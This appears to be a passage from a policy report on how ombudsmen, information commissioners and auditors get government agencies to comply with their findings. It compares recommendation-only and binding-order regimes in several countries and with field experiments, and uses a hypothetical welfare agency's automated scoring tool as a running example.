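The headline figure in Anderson's report is 92%, the share of the 73 accepted recommendations that agencies implemented fully or partly. The report discloses this method, but the figure excludes the four recommendations that agencies refused and gives partial implementation the same weight as full implementation.

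Partial implementation can achieve most of what a recommendation was meant to do, or very little of it. Suppose an overseer recommends that the benefits agency telephone the families of people with half-empty forms and then rescore everyone on the waiting list. The agency has partly implemented this if it rescores everyone but one regional office is late with the calls. It has also partly implemented it if it makes the calls only for new applicants and leaves the existing list alone, in which case the mother with dementia still ranks 300th.

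Agencies had little time to act, which explains some of the gap between 95% and 44%. When the office began its formal follow-up in July 2021, they had had 12 months to act on three of the reports, less than 12 on five others and less than four on the remaining two. The pandemic also slowed some agencies. Many of the 35 unfinished changes were presumably finished later. An earlier volume, covering reports from July 2017 to June 2019, found that agencies had fully or partly implemented 98% of accepted recommendations, but its follow-up started more than a year after most of the reports came out. The drop from 98% to 92% is therefore weak evidence that agencies had become less cooperative.

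The content of the recommendations also matters. Of the 77 recommendations, 45 concerned policies and procedures, 12 concerned communication with the public, and only one concerned service delivery. An agency can often satisfy a recommendation about procedures by rewriting a manual, though a new procedure can change how thousands of decisions are made. Anderson expects an apology or a better explanation to come sooner than a systems upgrade.

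The follow-up also made a difference. The office sent agencies its preliminary views and told them what it needed to see before marking a recommendation as implemented. Some agencies then did more, including one that set dates for carrying out recommendations it had previously only noted or partly accepted. The office got these changes with letters and a deadline, which is modest evidence that persuasion works. The same agencies might have looked worse if nobody had been about to publish a score.

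These counts mostly leave out one of the office's best-known subjects, the automated system that Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, used to raise and recover debts. The office reported on the system in April 2017 and April 2019, but neither volume reviews how the government carried out those recommendations. The office called another review "unwarranted" because the 2019 report had already followed up the 2017 one and the government paused the programme in November 2019. The second volume does include an April 2021 report on the Income Compliance Program, a later name for the same scheme.

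The explanation is reasonable, since there is little point in checking improvements to a programme that has stopped. But the pause came more than two and a half years after the first report. The two volumes give no score for the recommendations the office made while the debt system was running, and readers cannot tell this from the 98% and 92% figures alone. That period is the most relevant to an overseer who wants an agency to change or stop an automated system.

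### Offices with almost no refusals

Some ombudsmen report even fewer problems. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) can lay a special report before the Scottish Parliament when a public body leaves an injustice without a remedy. From its creation in 2002 to March 2021, it never needed to, according to SPSO's *Will the Ombudsman's recommendations be accepted?* (2021). The office also says it follows up every recommendation rigorously.

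Scottish bodies have gone nearly two decades without a refusal, which is unlikely to be luck. But the recommendations they have agreed to are mostly modest. A Scottish Parliament paper lists the usual remedies as an apology or explanation, a practical step such as looking at an application again, repayment of a loss, and other redress that is "likely to be non-financial". The office made 487 recommendations in 2024–25, of which 54% concerned learning and improvement, according to SPSO's *Annual Report 2024-25*. The ombudsman also decides whether a body has done enough, and whether a special report is worth the damage to the relationship. The absence of special reports therefore shows that open conflict is rare, but not whether bodies complied fully or the office accepted compromises.

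England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about councils and care providers, has for years reported compliance above 99%. It usually discusses the remedy with the council before finishing a case, and many of its published decisions list the remedy under the heading "Agreed action". The compliance rate therefore largely measures whether councils do what they have already agreed to do. That may be what matters most to a complainant, but it is much weaker evidence of how councils would respond to a remedy they had opposed.

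Local Government Lawyer reports on one exception, involving a small sum, in which an English council answered an ombudsman's report with a late apology and only part of the recommended money. The ombudsman, Michael King, published a further report and said that the council had shown the family "a great deal of disrespect". Because the council had done some of what he asked, a more generous count might have recorded the case as a partial success.

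The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses a stricter measure. It calculates the share of its recommendations from four years earlier that agencies have implemented, because agencies seldom carry out recommendations they have left open for that long. In recent years the share has been roughly three-quarters. This is lower than the Australian figures, probably because the office makes harder requests and counts more strictly. Weaker persuasion is a less likely explanation, since the office reports to the body that sets agencies' budgets. The Australian figures might fall to a similar level if someone returned to them later and counted only finished work.

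### A refusal worth billions

The British government's treatment of women born in the 1950s would barely affect any of these rates. Parliament had raised women's state pension age from 60, and many women said they learned of it too late to plan. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates government departments, found that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to write to them. Its final report, in March 2024, recommended compensation and suggested £1,000 to £2,950 for each woman. Paying everyone affected would have cost £3.5 billion to £10.5 billion. The ombudsman expected the department to refuse and asked Parliament to step in.

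In December 2024 the government accepted that there had been maladministration, apologised for a 28-month delay in sending the letters, and declined to pay compensation. Ministers argued that most of the women already knew the pension age was rising, that earlier letters would have made little difference, and that a flat payment to millions of people would be unfair and poor value for taxpayers. Campaigners took the decision to court. In November 2025 the government agreed to reconsider because the minister had not been shown a relevant old departmental study. In January 2026 it again refused compensation.

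Besides the cost, ministers could dispute whether there was anything to compensate without disputing the facts, because the ombudsman had not found that the delay caused the women a direct financial loss. The courts had drawn the same distinction between a finding and a remedy in the earlier dispute over company pensions. The government accepted the finding and apologized, but refused the remedy. Nearly two years after the ombudsman appealed to Parliament, political pressure had led the government to reconsider its decision but not to pay compensation.

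A compliance rate would count all this as one refusal. If an ombudsman made 1,000 recommendations, 999 for payments of £500 and the last for £3.5 billion, and agencies refused only the last, the compliance rate would be 99.9%, but complainants would receive about 0.01% of the money recommended. No real office has a caseload like that, and most recommendations involve no money, but the example shows that a compliance rate doesn't measure how much is at stake in each recommendation.

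### Disputes that never reach a recommendation

Most of the distortions described so far make agencies look more compliant than they are, but early settlement makes them look less compliant. In 2019 EU institutions settled 178 cases after the ombudsman raised them but before it proposed anything, and none of these counts towards the acceptance rate. If each had counted as one accepted proposal, the rate would have been about 92% instead of 79%. This estimate is rough because it mixes cases with proposals.

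Such settlements are not always trivial. In one case, the Commission had recovered about €100,000 from a German company after auditing an EU-funded project in Namibia. During the ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission persuaded the Namibian authorities to accept part of the responsibility and repaid the company nearly all of the money. A defender of persuasion can fairly say that the acceptance rate leaves out the ombudsman's best work.

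Most European Ombudsman inquiries now end with the institution settling the matter or with a full or partial solution. This happened in 255 (63%) of the 405 inquiries closed in 2025, while only 17 (4%) ended in a finding of maladministration. According to the European Parliament's report, the shares in 2024 were 61% and 8%. The office wants this to continue, and it is responding to the disappointing replies of 2024 by putting more effort into dialogue and early solutions.

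That may well help complainants, who get an answer sooner. But as with New Zealand's informal settlements, outsiders cannot tell what complainants gave up, and the European figures combine partial and full solutions.

Ombudsmen are often suspected of asking for less in formal requests when they expect a refusal, which can happen without bad faith. In 2020 the Australian office issued guidelines telling its staff to write clear, specific and measurable recommendations that agencies could readily understand and implement. This is good practice, since an agency can use a vague recommendation to avoid acting for years. But "update the procedure by June" meets those standards more easily than "stop using the tool until it is fair". The published figures cover only what an office decided to ask for, so they can't show how often it held back.

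### A demand to suspend a system

Suppose an ombudsman with a 99% compliance rate recommends that the benefits agency suspend its home-care scoring tool. That rate alone does not make the agency almost certain to comply, as simple arithmetic shows.

If agencies carried out 990 of 1,000 recommendations, and 10 of the 1,000 were demands to suspend a major system, agencies could have refused all 10. If 50 were such demands, agencies must have complied with at least 40. If *r* is the overall rate and *m* is the share of recommendations that are major demands, the lowest possible rate for major demands is 1 − (1 − *r*)/*m*, or zero if that is negative. Agencies with a 99% overall rate could therefore have refused every demand of a type that makes up 1% or less of all recommendations. With an 80% rate, they could have refused every demand of a type that makes up 20% or less.

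Demands to suspend a major system are surely much rarer than that, and neither the European nor the Australian breakdown has a category for them. Agencies could therefore refuse all such demands, or comply with all of them, without much effect on the overall rate. Any estimate of how often they comply has to come from other evidence.

The nearest European example is discouraging. Companies must apply for authorisation to use certain dangerous chemicals in the EU. The Commission had three months to prepare a draft decision on each application but took 14.5 months on average, and in 2024 the ombudsman found maladministration. The ombudsman recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss applications that lacked enough information, so that those companies could no longer use the substances, and that it review its slow internal procedures. The Commission did not accept the recommendation on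 dismissals or address the one on procedures, and the ombudsman closed the inquiry with both problems unresolved. Members of the European Parliament have since urged the Commission to follow the recommendations. This is one case, and it concerns chemicals rather than algorithms, but the request to dismiss applications was similar in kind because it would have stopped something already in use while officials worked through a backlog.

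European bodies have also recently refused much less demanding requests. The Commission declined to assess whether it could release a risk report by the social media platform X, even though X had itself published a redacted version. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026) reports that the ombudsman maintained her finding of maladministration. The Commission had argued that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an open investigation. Agencies using AI tools bought from private suppliers could raise similar objections, so an overseer might meet resistance even when asking only for an explanation.

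The benefits agency might still agree to suspend the tool, and would be more likely to if it had its own doubts or if staff could do the ranking by hand without much delay. How difficult a demand is to meet and how committed the agency is to the system are probably better predictors of compliance than the average rate at which agencies follow the ombudsman's recommendations.

An agency that accepts a recommendation may still take months to act on it. The Australian agencies accepted 95% of recommendations, but by the follow-up they had fully implemented fewer than half of the ones they accepted. Partial implementation may be good enough for a rewritten manual, but for a suspension it could mean that the agency has stopped using the tool for new applicants while still using the existing ranking to decide who is offered care.

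## Reforms that made recommendations binding

An average compliance rate mixes easy requests with hard ones, so comparing an ombudsman in one country with a regulator in another shows little about the effect of the power to give orders. Comparing a single office before and after its powers changed is more useful. South Africa, Canada, New Zealand and the Netherlands have each made some of an overseer's conclusions binding. None of these reforms was about AI, and other things usually changed along with the law.

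### A ruling about a president's house

South Africa's 1996 constitution allows the Public Protector, the country's ombudsman, to investigate improper conduct in government, report on it and "take appropriate remedial action". For almost twenty years it was unclear whether agencies had to obey. In 2014 a High Court judge ruled that they could reject remedial action if they had rational grounds, much as English judges had held in the dispute over company pensions. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, as the opposition party the Democratic Alliance noted in the Constitutional Court case that settled the question (Democratic Alliance, 2016).

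In March 2016 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's remedial action was binding unless a court set it aside. The case concerned Nkandla, President Jacob Zuma's private home, where the state had spent R246 million on security upgrades. The Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, had found that Zuma and his family unduly benefited, and had told him to repay a reasonable part of the cost of the non-security work. After the ruling, an agency could no longer disregard her findings because it preferred its own view of the facts. Zuma later repaid R7.8 million.

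The judges accepted that some remedial action requires only proper consideration, in a passage quoted in *Transparency, Fairness and Accountability*, a lecture by the current Public Protector (Gcaleka, 2025). What a remedy requires therefore depends on its wording. In another report, Madonsela had asked Zuma to consider disciplining a minister, and a president could comply by considering it and deciding not to.

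Nobody seems to have measured how often agencies complied before the ruling. Madonsela said in 2014 that her office had issued fewer than 30 formal reports in the previous year and that agencies had quietly carried out the remedial action in most of them, according to SowetanLIVE's *Presidency does co-operate* (2014). She was responding to a public impression that the president ignored her, so she had a reason to stress the successes. Her office also had trouble tracking implementation. It produced only two of the four internal reports it had planned on the subject for 2014/15 because agencies replied late, according to Public Protector South Africa's *Annual Report 2014/15* (2015).

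Three years after the ruling, Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, publicly listed 38 matters in which institutions had not carried out binding remedial action. Daily Maverick's *Public Protector names and shames non-compliant institutions* (2019) reports that the institutions included the National Treasury, the state electricity company and the army. Mkhwebane said that agencies followed her reports more often than not, but that her office could not afford to take every refusal to court. She had therefore gone back to publicity, the usual tool of an ombudsman who can only recommend, and she called it a tragedy that she had to.

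One of the 38 matters involved pensioners from Venda, a territory that apartheid governments had treated as a separate state. In 2011 the Public Protector found that they had lost benefits when officials privatised their pension fund. After a follow-up report in 2016, the Treasury ran its own investigation and disagreed. By 2019 the dispute was only just heading to court.

Institutions had gone to court to challenge 21 of the 70 reports Mkhwebane had issued since 2016, and she was defending only 13 of those cases because she lacked resources. Some increase in litigation was predictable. Before the ruling, an agency that disliked a report could try ignoring it without penalty, but now its only lawful way to avoid complying was to sue. An overseer who cannot afford to defend a report may lose in court even when the report is right.

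### The order to rewrite the Reserve Bank's mandate

Some of the reports deserved to be overturned. In June 2017 Mkhwebane reported on a complaint that the state had never recovered the money spent on the South African Reserve Bank's apartheid-era rescue of Bankorp, a commercial bank that later became part of Absa. She ordered the chair of parliament's justice committee to begin amending the constitution to change the Reserve Bank's primary purpose from protecting the value of the currency to promoting economic growth and citizens' well-being.

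The Reserve Bank challenged that part of Mkhwebane's report in court, she did not defend it, and the High Court set it aside in August 2017. The following year, the court ruled on her instruction that a state investigating unit reopen its inquiry and recover money from Absa. It found basic errors in the report and held that this remedial action was also unconstitutional (Govender and Swanepoel, 2020, *The Powers of the Office of the Public Protector*). The court also criticised Mkhwebane's understanding of her role and held that she could reasonably be suspected of bias.

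This is the leading example of an overseer going too far with binding power. The proposal would have been eccentric but harmless as a recommendation. When Mel Smith, the New Zealand ombudsman, asked parliament to consider changing the biosecurity law, legislators were free to say no. Mkhwebane's order would have required South African legislators to start changing the constitution in response to a complaint about an old debt. She had gone beyond correcting maladministration and was choosing the country's monetary policy, which clearly illustrates the democratic objection to binding orders.

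The safeguard worked, and it took only about two months. But the Reserve Bank has excellent lawyers and a strong incentive to use them. The right to challenge an order protects the people it affects only if someone uses it. If an overseer wrongly ordered a benefits agency to change how its home-care tool scored applicants, the agency might find it easier to comply than to sue, and the applicants who dropped down the list might never learn why.

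The Bankorp defeat may also have hurt the office in unrelated cases. An institution deciding whether to obey Mkhwebane or sue her had just seen a court throw out one of her most prominent reports, so it had reason to expect that suing would work, whatever the merits of its own case.

### What South Africa's 39% counts

Institutions are legally required to implement the Public Protector's remedial action, but Andries Nel, the deputy justice minister, has said that they implemented only 2% of it in 2022/23, 29% in 2023/24 and 39% by the end of March 2025. The government wants to reach at least 50%, according to Ndlela in *Justice Department wants Public Protector compliance upped to 50%*.

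The clearest account of what such a figure includes comes from a parliamentary hearing in 2023. A senior official in the Public Protector's office gave a breakdown for April 2021 to March 2023, which TimesLIVE's *Only 3% of public protector's remedial actions implemented by state organs* (2023) reports:

| Status of remedial action | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 3% |
| Partly implemented | 26% |
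| Not implemented | 62% |
| Under review in court | 9% |

The 2% headline rate therefore counts only full implementation. Adding partial implementation brings it to 29%, which is also the official rate for the following year. If the office had begun to count partial implementation, much of the increase would come from the new definition rather than any change in what agencies did. But the match may be a coincidence, since the two figures cover different periods.

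Timing also lowers the figure. The breakdown ran up to March 2023 and reached parliament only weeks later, so agencies had little time to act on the latest reports. But Australian agencies also had less than a year to act on most of the recommendations in their ombudsman's follow-up, and they had fully carried out 42% of them. The South African shortfall is too large for timing alone to explain.

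Gcaleka puts compliance with the office's binding remedial action at 39% and with its recommendations at about 80%. The gap may reflect differences between the cases rather than a weakness of binding orders, because the office does not choose between orders and recommendations at random. An investigator who expects an agency to cooperate can recommend a change, and may save remedial action for cases in which money has disappeared or an official should face discipline. Agencies would resist those demands more whether or not they were binding.

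Even before the ruling, the cases that led to formal reports were unusual. In the year to March 2014, the office concluded about 32,000 cases and issued fewer than 30 formal reports. It settled most complaints by getting the agency and the complainant to sign an agreement. The remaining disputes were presumably the worst ones, as with the formal recommendations that EU institutions so often reject.

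The rise from 2% to 39% is a reason not to blame binding power for low compliance, since remedial action had the same legal force in 2022 as in 2025. Gcaleka, who replaced Mkhwebane as Public Protector, attributes the rise to better quality control over reports and earlier discussions with the institutions under investigation. Her office also set up a unit to chase unfinished remedial action and began sending quarterly lists to the Speaker of parliament, who pressed institutions to comply. If these explanations are right, agencies obeyed more orders because the office got better at persuasion.

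The figures do show that a court cannot make agencies comply just by declaring an overseer's decisions binding. In January 2023 Gcaleka said that the office's enforcement unit lacked the capacity she wanted, according to IOL's *Public Protector concerned that only 2% of her office’s remedial actions are* (2023). In October 2025, nine years after the Nkandla ruling, President Cyril Ramaphosa was still urging officials to affirm that remedial action binds them, according to SAnews' *President reflects on the Public Protector’s 30 years of existence* (2025).

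### Orders by the hundred in Canada

Canada's Information Commissioner investigates complaints from people who asked the federal government for documents and got them late, incomplete or not at all. Until 2019, the commissioner could only recommend. If an institution refused, the commissioner had to decide whether to take it to court. *The Information Commissioner of Canada and The Minister of National Defence* (Federal Court, 2014) began with a December 2010 request for which the defence department said it needed more than three extra years. The commissioner sued, and the department handed over the documents shortly before the hearing.

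Since June 2019 the commissioner has been able to issue a binding order when a complaint is justified. An institution that disagrees must apply to the Federal Court for a review, which shifts the work of suing from the commissioner to the institution. The current commissioner, Caroline Maynard, barely used the power at first, as the figures in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) show:

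| Year (April to March) | Investigations concluded | Orders | Share ending in an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 4,060 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 2021–22 | 6,787 | 27 | 0.4% |
| 2022–23 | 8,089 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 2023–24 | 4,183 | 310 | 7.4% |
| 2024–25 | 4,108 | 375 | 9.1% |
| 2025–26 | 3,955 | 340 | 8.6% |

The share rose partly because the complaints changed. Between 2021 and 2023, representatives of would-be immigrants filed thousands of complaints about late files, and the number fell once the immigration department got faster. That roughly halved the number of investigations between 2022–23 and 2023–24. But the number of orders also grew, and Maynard has described a deliberate change of approach. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2026), she told MPs that her office now gives institutions less time and does not hesitate to issue an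 order. She said that under the old system, the two sides would negotiate a date and the institution would then miss it.

The orders are mostly uncontroversial. Of the 340 issued in 2025–26, 288 (85%) were about late replies or excessive extensions, and required the institution to answer by a certain date. These orders enforce a deadline that Parliament had already set and the institution had usually missed, so most of the democratic objection doesn't apply to them. The other 52 were about refusals, where the institution and the commissioner could reasonably disagree over what the law allowed. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, for instance, is fighting an order to reveal how many people pay for its streaming service.

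Institutions challenged 22 orders in court that year, about 6% of the number issued, down from 31 the year before. The courts sometimes overrule the commissioner. In one case, the Federal Court of Appeal decided that Export Development Canada, a government lender, could withhold information that Commissioner Maynard had ordered it to release, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025).

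Eighteen of the 22 challenges disputed only the date by which the institution had to reply. The institution usually files its challenge, keeps working on the request, sends its answer and then drops the case. Of 16 such cases carried over from 2024–25, 15 ended this way and one reached a hearing. An institution can therefore use a court challenge to give itself more time. The orders still sped up replies. In 69% of the challenges over extensions, the institution answered between two months and two years before the end of the period it had originally claimed.

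Results vary widely by institution. Orders against Library and Archives Canada fell from 109 in 2023–24 to 16 in 2025–26, and its backlog of complaints shrank. The commissioner credits the institution's senior managers, an action plan that followed her 2022 recommendations, and more attention to funding, so orders were at most one of several causes. The minister responsible for the archives also brought 16 of the year's 18 challenges over deadlines, so the drop in orders does not mean the institution had come to accept them.

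Orders against the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister, rose from none in 2021–22 to 63 in 2025–26. Many of the delayed requests to the office were for old, often secret records, which are slow to review. In 10 cases that ended in orders, the office failed to send the required notice saying whether it intended to comply.

It is hard to give a single compliance rate from these numbers. If institutions challenged 6% of the orders and openly defied a few more, they presumably obeyed most of the rest, but they did not always carry out unchallenged orders on time. There is also no comparable rate from before 2019. The best indirect evidence of improvement is that the backlog of complaints fell by 38% between March 2018 and March 2025, but Maynard's office also streamlined its investigations during those years.

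### When an institution neither obeys nor appeals

Some institutions neither carried out an order nor asked a court to review it. In July 2023 Maynard sued the head of Trans Mountain, a government-owned pipeline company, to make the company answer a request, according to Canadian Lawyer's *The Information Commissioner of Canada v. PRES AND CEO OF TRANS MOUNTAIN* (2023). By March 2025 she had brought eight such cases, six of them against the defence minister. In each case, she asked the court for a writ of mandamus, which orders a public authority to perform its legal duty. She called the cases a waste of money and the courts' time in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Letter to the President of the Treasury Board (March 2025)* (2025).

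One of the defence cases shows how slow this is. Maynard ordered the minister to answer a request by 30 November 2023. The minister neither answered nor appealed by that date, so she went to court on 18 December. On 8 January 2025, the court dismissed the case as moot because there was no longer a live dispute, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Information Commissioner of Canada v. Minister of National Defence*.

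Maynard had foreseen the problem and, while parliament was debating the reform, proposed that the Federal Court be able to certify her orders, so that an institution that ignored one would risk contempt of court. In testimony republished on openparliament.ca, she recalled the government replying that this was unnecessary because it would obey her orders.

Suing seems to have worked. Maynard told MPs in September 2025 that ignored orders had become "less of an issue" since institutions realised she would go to court (openparliament.ca, 2025). In other testimony that month, she said institutions had answered the requests before a judge could rule (openparliament.ca, 2025). But two months later she had to sue the health minister over another ignored order. She dropped that case in March 2026 after the minister complied in full.

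Enforcement costs money even when it succeeds. Maynard hired three more lawyers, at about 500,000 Canadian dollars a year, and had to pay them from her existing budget. An opposition MP told the committee in 2026 that the justice department had spent 1.63 million dollars on litigation involving her office. These sums are small for a national government but would seriously burden an ombudsman in a small province or a poor country.

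Canada is also an early test of whether binding power makes an overseer legalistic, as some fear. Litigation has clearly increased, and some government officials have talked about taking the order power away. But informal resolution has continued. In 2025–26, about 70% of investigations ended without a finding, usually because the complainant got an answer or withdrew. Institutions may settle more readily when they know an order could follow, though they might have settled anyway.

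The reform is narrower than an order power over AI systems would be. The commissioner can issue orders about records that somebody requested, but she can only recommend changes to how an institution works. In one case she recommended that the head of the Privy Council Office review the slow approval process behind its delays. He did not say whether he would, and her office saw no improvement in later investigations. By the time she investigated the border agency's use of the messaging service Slack during work on its ArriveCAN pandemic app, the agency had deleted the entire workspace. It accepted all six of her recommendations for preventing this in future, but she could not order it to adopt them.

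### A veto that the whole Cabinet must own

Under New Zealand's Official Information Act of 1982, an ombudsman who finds that an agency wrongly withheld information makes a recommendation, which the agency has a public duty to follow after 20 working days unless ministers intervene. The agency therefore cannot avoid the recommendation by failing to reply, as it can with an ordinary one.

At first, a responsible minister acting alone could veto a recommendation, and by the usual count ministers did so 14 times between 1983 and 1987. Since 1987, Parliament has required an Order in Council for a veto, a formal decision that the Cabinet takes collectively and must publish with its reasons. No Cabinet is known to have used this veto.

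The ombudsman's power hardly changed, but overruling the ombudsman became politically harder. A minister embarrassed by a document could once suppress it alone, but now has to persuade colleagues to share the blame for keeping it secret. Elected politicians still have the last word, which answers much of the objection that binding recommendations are undemocratic, though they appear unwilling to use it on these terms.

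Other explanations are possible. The first vetoes came when open government was new, and ministers may have become used to disclosure by 1987. The ombudsmen may also have learned which recommendations would provoke a veto and softened them. An agency that cannot get a veto can still drag out the investigation, which may be part of the friction Mai Chen described. The absence of vetoes shows that Cabinets have avoided open refusals, but agencies may still be withholding information they should release.

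It is also uncertain whether the same restraint would hold for an AI system. Releasing a document is usually a single event, and the embarrassment fades. But if an overseer ordered the benefits agency to suspend its home-care tool, the agency would have to pay for manual assessments every week until the order ended. A Cabinet facing that bill might be willing to sign a veto and publish its reasons.

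### Stopping an operation while it runs

The Dutch reform comes closest to giving an overseer the power to switch off a working system. The CTIVD, an independent committee, checks whether the country's two intelligence services obey the law. In its general oversight work, it traditionally issued reports and recommendations, and ministers could disagree with them. A separate body had to approve the most intrusive methods, such as hacking, before the services used them.

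The services complained that this did not suit cyber operations, in which a target may change servers overnight. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. It moves some oversight from before an operation to during it. This gives the services more flexibility, and in return the CTIVD can order them to stop an unlawful operation and destroy the data they collected. Ministers who disagree can appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court.

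This arrangement would suit software that changes after approval, because an overseer that can watch a system in use and stop it does not have to rely on the original tests. The CTIVD also has specialist staff and direct access to the services' systems, which an ordinary ombudsman lacks.

There is little evidence yet on how well the Dutch power works. The law is less than three years old and the operations are secret, so outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate. A small number of published orders could mean that the services obey the law, that the committee is cautious, or that the services stop as soon as it raises a concern.

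### The cost of doing nothing

In all four countries, an agency that objects to a binding decision can officially contest it. The reforms differ more in what happens when the agency does nothing. In South Africa and Canada, inaction is unlawful but carries no automatic penalty, and the overseer has to find the money and staff to sue. In New Zealand, an agency that does not respond comes under a duty to comply, although somebody may still have to go to court if the agency ignores that duty.

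Canada has managed better than South Africa partly because it has had fewer open refusals. Maynard could sue a handful of institutions one at a time, and the others could see that she would. Mkhwebane had 38 matters outstanding and lacked the budget to pursue them all, so each institution could reasonably expect to get away with refusing. Defiance probably encourages more defiance, because agencies know that an enforcement budget that is adequate when 2% of them refuse will be far too small when 60% do.

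The two countries' orders also differed in what they required. Most Canadian orders required a reply by a certain date, whereas South African remedial action could require an institution to discipline an official, recover money or rebuild its internal controls. An order to reconfigure an AI system is more like the South African orders. Canada's experience may therefore be too optimistic a guide to how such an order would fare, even under a government that respects its courts.

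Delay also does more harm when an order concerns a system. The Canadian defence case lasted about 55 weeks from filing to dismissal. If the benefits agency held out that long against an order to fix its scoring tool, the tool would misrank about 1,100 more people. The agency could then repair the tool just before the hearing, and the court might dismiss the case without addressing those people. Certification of the kind Maynard proposed would shorten the wait, because the overseer could go straight to contempt proceedings. An order could also require the agency to rescore everyone affected since the original deadline, so holding out would only add to its work.

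Somebody also has to check that the agency has complied. Unlike a person who asked for a document and knows whether it has arrived, a family on the waiting list cannot see whether the agency has stopped scoring blank answers as "no difficulty". A letter from the agency saying so proves very little. The overseer would have to run partly completed forms through the tool and check the scores, then repeat the test after the next software update.

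## Experiments and surveys on what makes agencies comply

When Canada and South Africa made an overseer's decisions binding, the overseer's budget, leadership or caseload also changed, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the law itself. An experiment can separate these influences. If researchers choose at random which cases to watch, the watched and unwatched cases should be otherwise alike, so a difference in how officials treat them probably comes from the watching. The experiments closest to this question concern corruption and waste, not AI.

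### Building permits in Querétaro

Paul Lagunes, who studies corruption at Columbia University, tested whether officials in the permits office of the Mexican city of Querétaro work more carefully when an outsider checks them. In *Monitoring Corruption in Mexico*, Lagunes (2016) reports that 63% of applications for building permits had at least one significant irregularity, and that the office rejected only 19% of those. Some applications avoided the word "mall" and asked for a "conglomerate of stores" instead.

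Lagunes picked 50 new applications at random and told the office's director and examiners that he would review all the documents in them. He secretly reviewed another 50 through the government's computer network. For the first few weeks, officials treated the two groups almost the same. After eight weeks, Lagunes gave senior officials a report on specific problems, and the city's Buildings Secretary told the staff to be more careful. They then spent longer on applications, found more irregularities and rejected more.

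Lagunes (2015), in *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative*, concluded that monitoring needs to be backed by a threat of punishment. The evidence about monitoring is better than the evidence about the threat. The applications that officials knew he was monitoring were chosen at random, so the small difference in the early weeks is a fair test of monitoring alone, although 100 applications in one office are too few to detect a modest effect. The Secretary's warning went to the whole office at once, with no unwarned office for comparison. Officials might have become stricter in the ninth week without the warning, perhaps because they had realised by then that the reviewer was serious.

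The Secretary also put fairly mild pressure on staff, asking for more care and leaving them to infer that carelessness might have consequences. Lagunes had no power over anyone but reported to someone who did, much as an ombudsman reports to a minister, so the result supports recommendations made to someone with power at least as much as binding orders. But the Secretary had given him free access to staff and files, and evidently wanted to know what he found. The head of a benefits agency who had personally approved a care-scoring tool might read a similar report and do nothing.

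Lagunes's 2021 book, *The Eye and the Whip*, adds experiments in Peru and New York. In Peru, Lagunes (2017), in *Guardians of accountability*, sent letters to half of 200 district governments, telling officials that a civil society organisation was monitoring particular public works with the support of the national comptroller. The districts that received letters spent less and completed 85% of their works, compared with 87% in the other districts. EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* puts the cost of the experiment at no more than $130,000 and the apparent savings at nearly $9 million.

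This is useful evidence against the fear that monitoring makes officials afraid to act, but it cannot separate the effect of monitoring from that of official backing, because every letter contained both. The New York experiment left out the threat of sanctions and found no effect among 211 properties due for a new tax assessment. Lagunes and his co-author Yanying Hao thought there might have been little corruption left to find, so the result does not clearly show that monitoring needs the threat of sanctions to work. Taylor (2023), in a review of *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, also questions whether the interventions curbed corruption or only inefficiency, and asks what happens after the researchers leave.

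Power over an agency's decisions can have drawbacks that monitoring does not. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, by Bandiera, Best and colleagues, reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority from monitors to the officers reduced prices by 9% by itself, without reducing quality, and the effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. An overseer that had to approve every change to an agency's chatbot could cause similar delays.

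### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's municipal audits involve a much larger sample and heavier penalties. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors visits each municipality for a week or two. The office publishes the findings and sends them to prosecutors, the police, the courts and the municipal council.

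In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017; *Journal of Political Economy*, 2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Across 983 audits between 2006 and 2013, auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. An earlier audit also made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely, from a baseline of roughly 3% of municipalities a year.

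Because the audits were assigned by lottery, they probably caused the fall. To test whether mayors had instead learned to hide corruption better, the economists looked for shifts into other types of corruption or other areas of spending and found none.

It is harder to say why corruption fell, because every audit exposed a mayor to both voters and prosecutors, so the lottery did not compare watching alone with watching plus sanctions. Avis and colleagues separated the two with a mathematical model of a mayor who weighs the gains from corruption against the risks. In the model, the chance of legal action is (γ₀ + γ₁*a*)*e*, where *e* is the effort the mayor puts into corruption and *a* is 1 with an audit and 0 without one. With γ₀ and γ₁ estimated from the data, the chance for a mayor with an average level of corruption is 9.8% without an audit and about 12% with one. Mayors do not know how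 likely an audit is, and they raise their guess when auditors visit their own town or, if there is local media to report it, a neighbouring one.

On this model, fear of legal action explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Fear of losing votes explains nearly all of the rest, and voters' removal of corrupt mayors explains almost nothing. The 72% is much less certain than the 7.9%. The margin of error for the legal effect runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate, and the economists had to assume how much legal action harms a mayor. A simpler comparison, also imprecise, points the same way. Audits seemed to affect second-term mayors, who cannot stand again, about as much as first-term mayors.

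In the model, frequent inspection also appears to do as much as harsh punishment. When Avis and colleagues simulated a 10% increase in legal costs, corruption fell by 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduced it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term ones. If there is already some penalty for ignoring an overseer's findings, a legislature with money for only one reform might therefore do as well by paying the overseer to test more AI systems as by raising the penalty.

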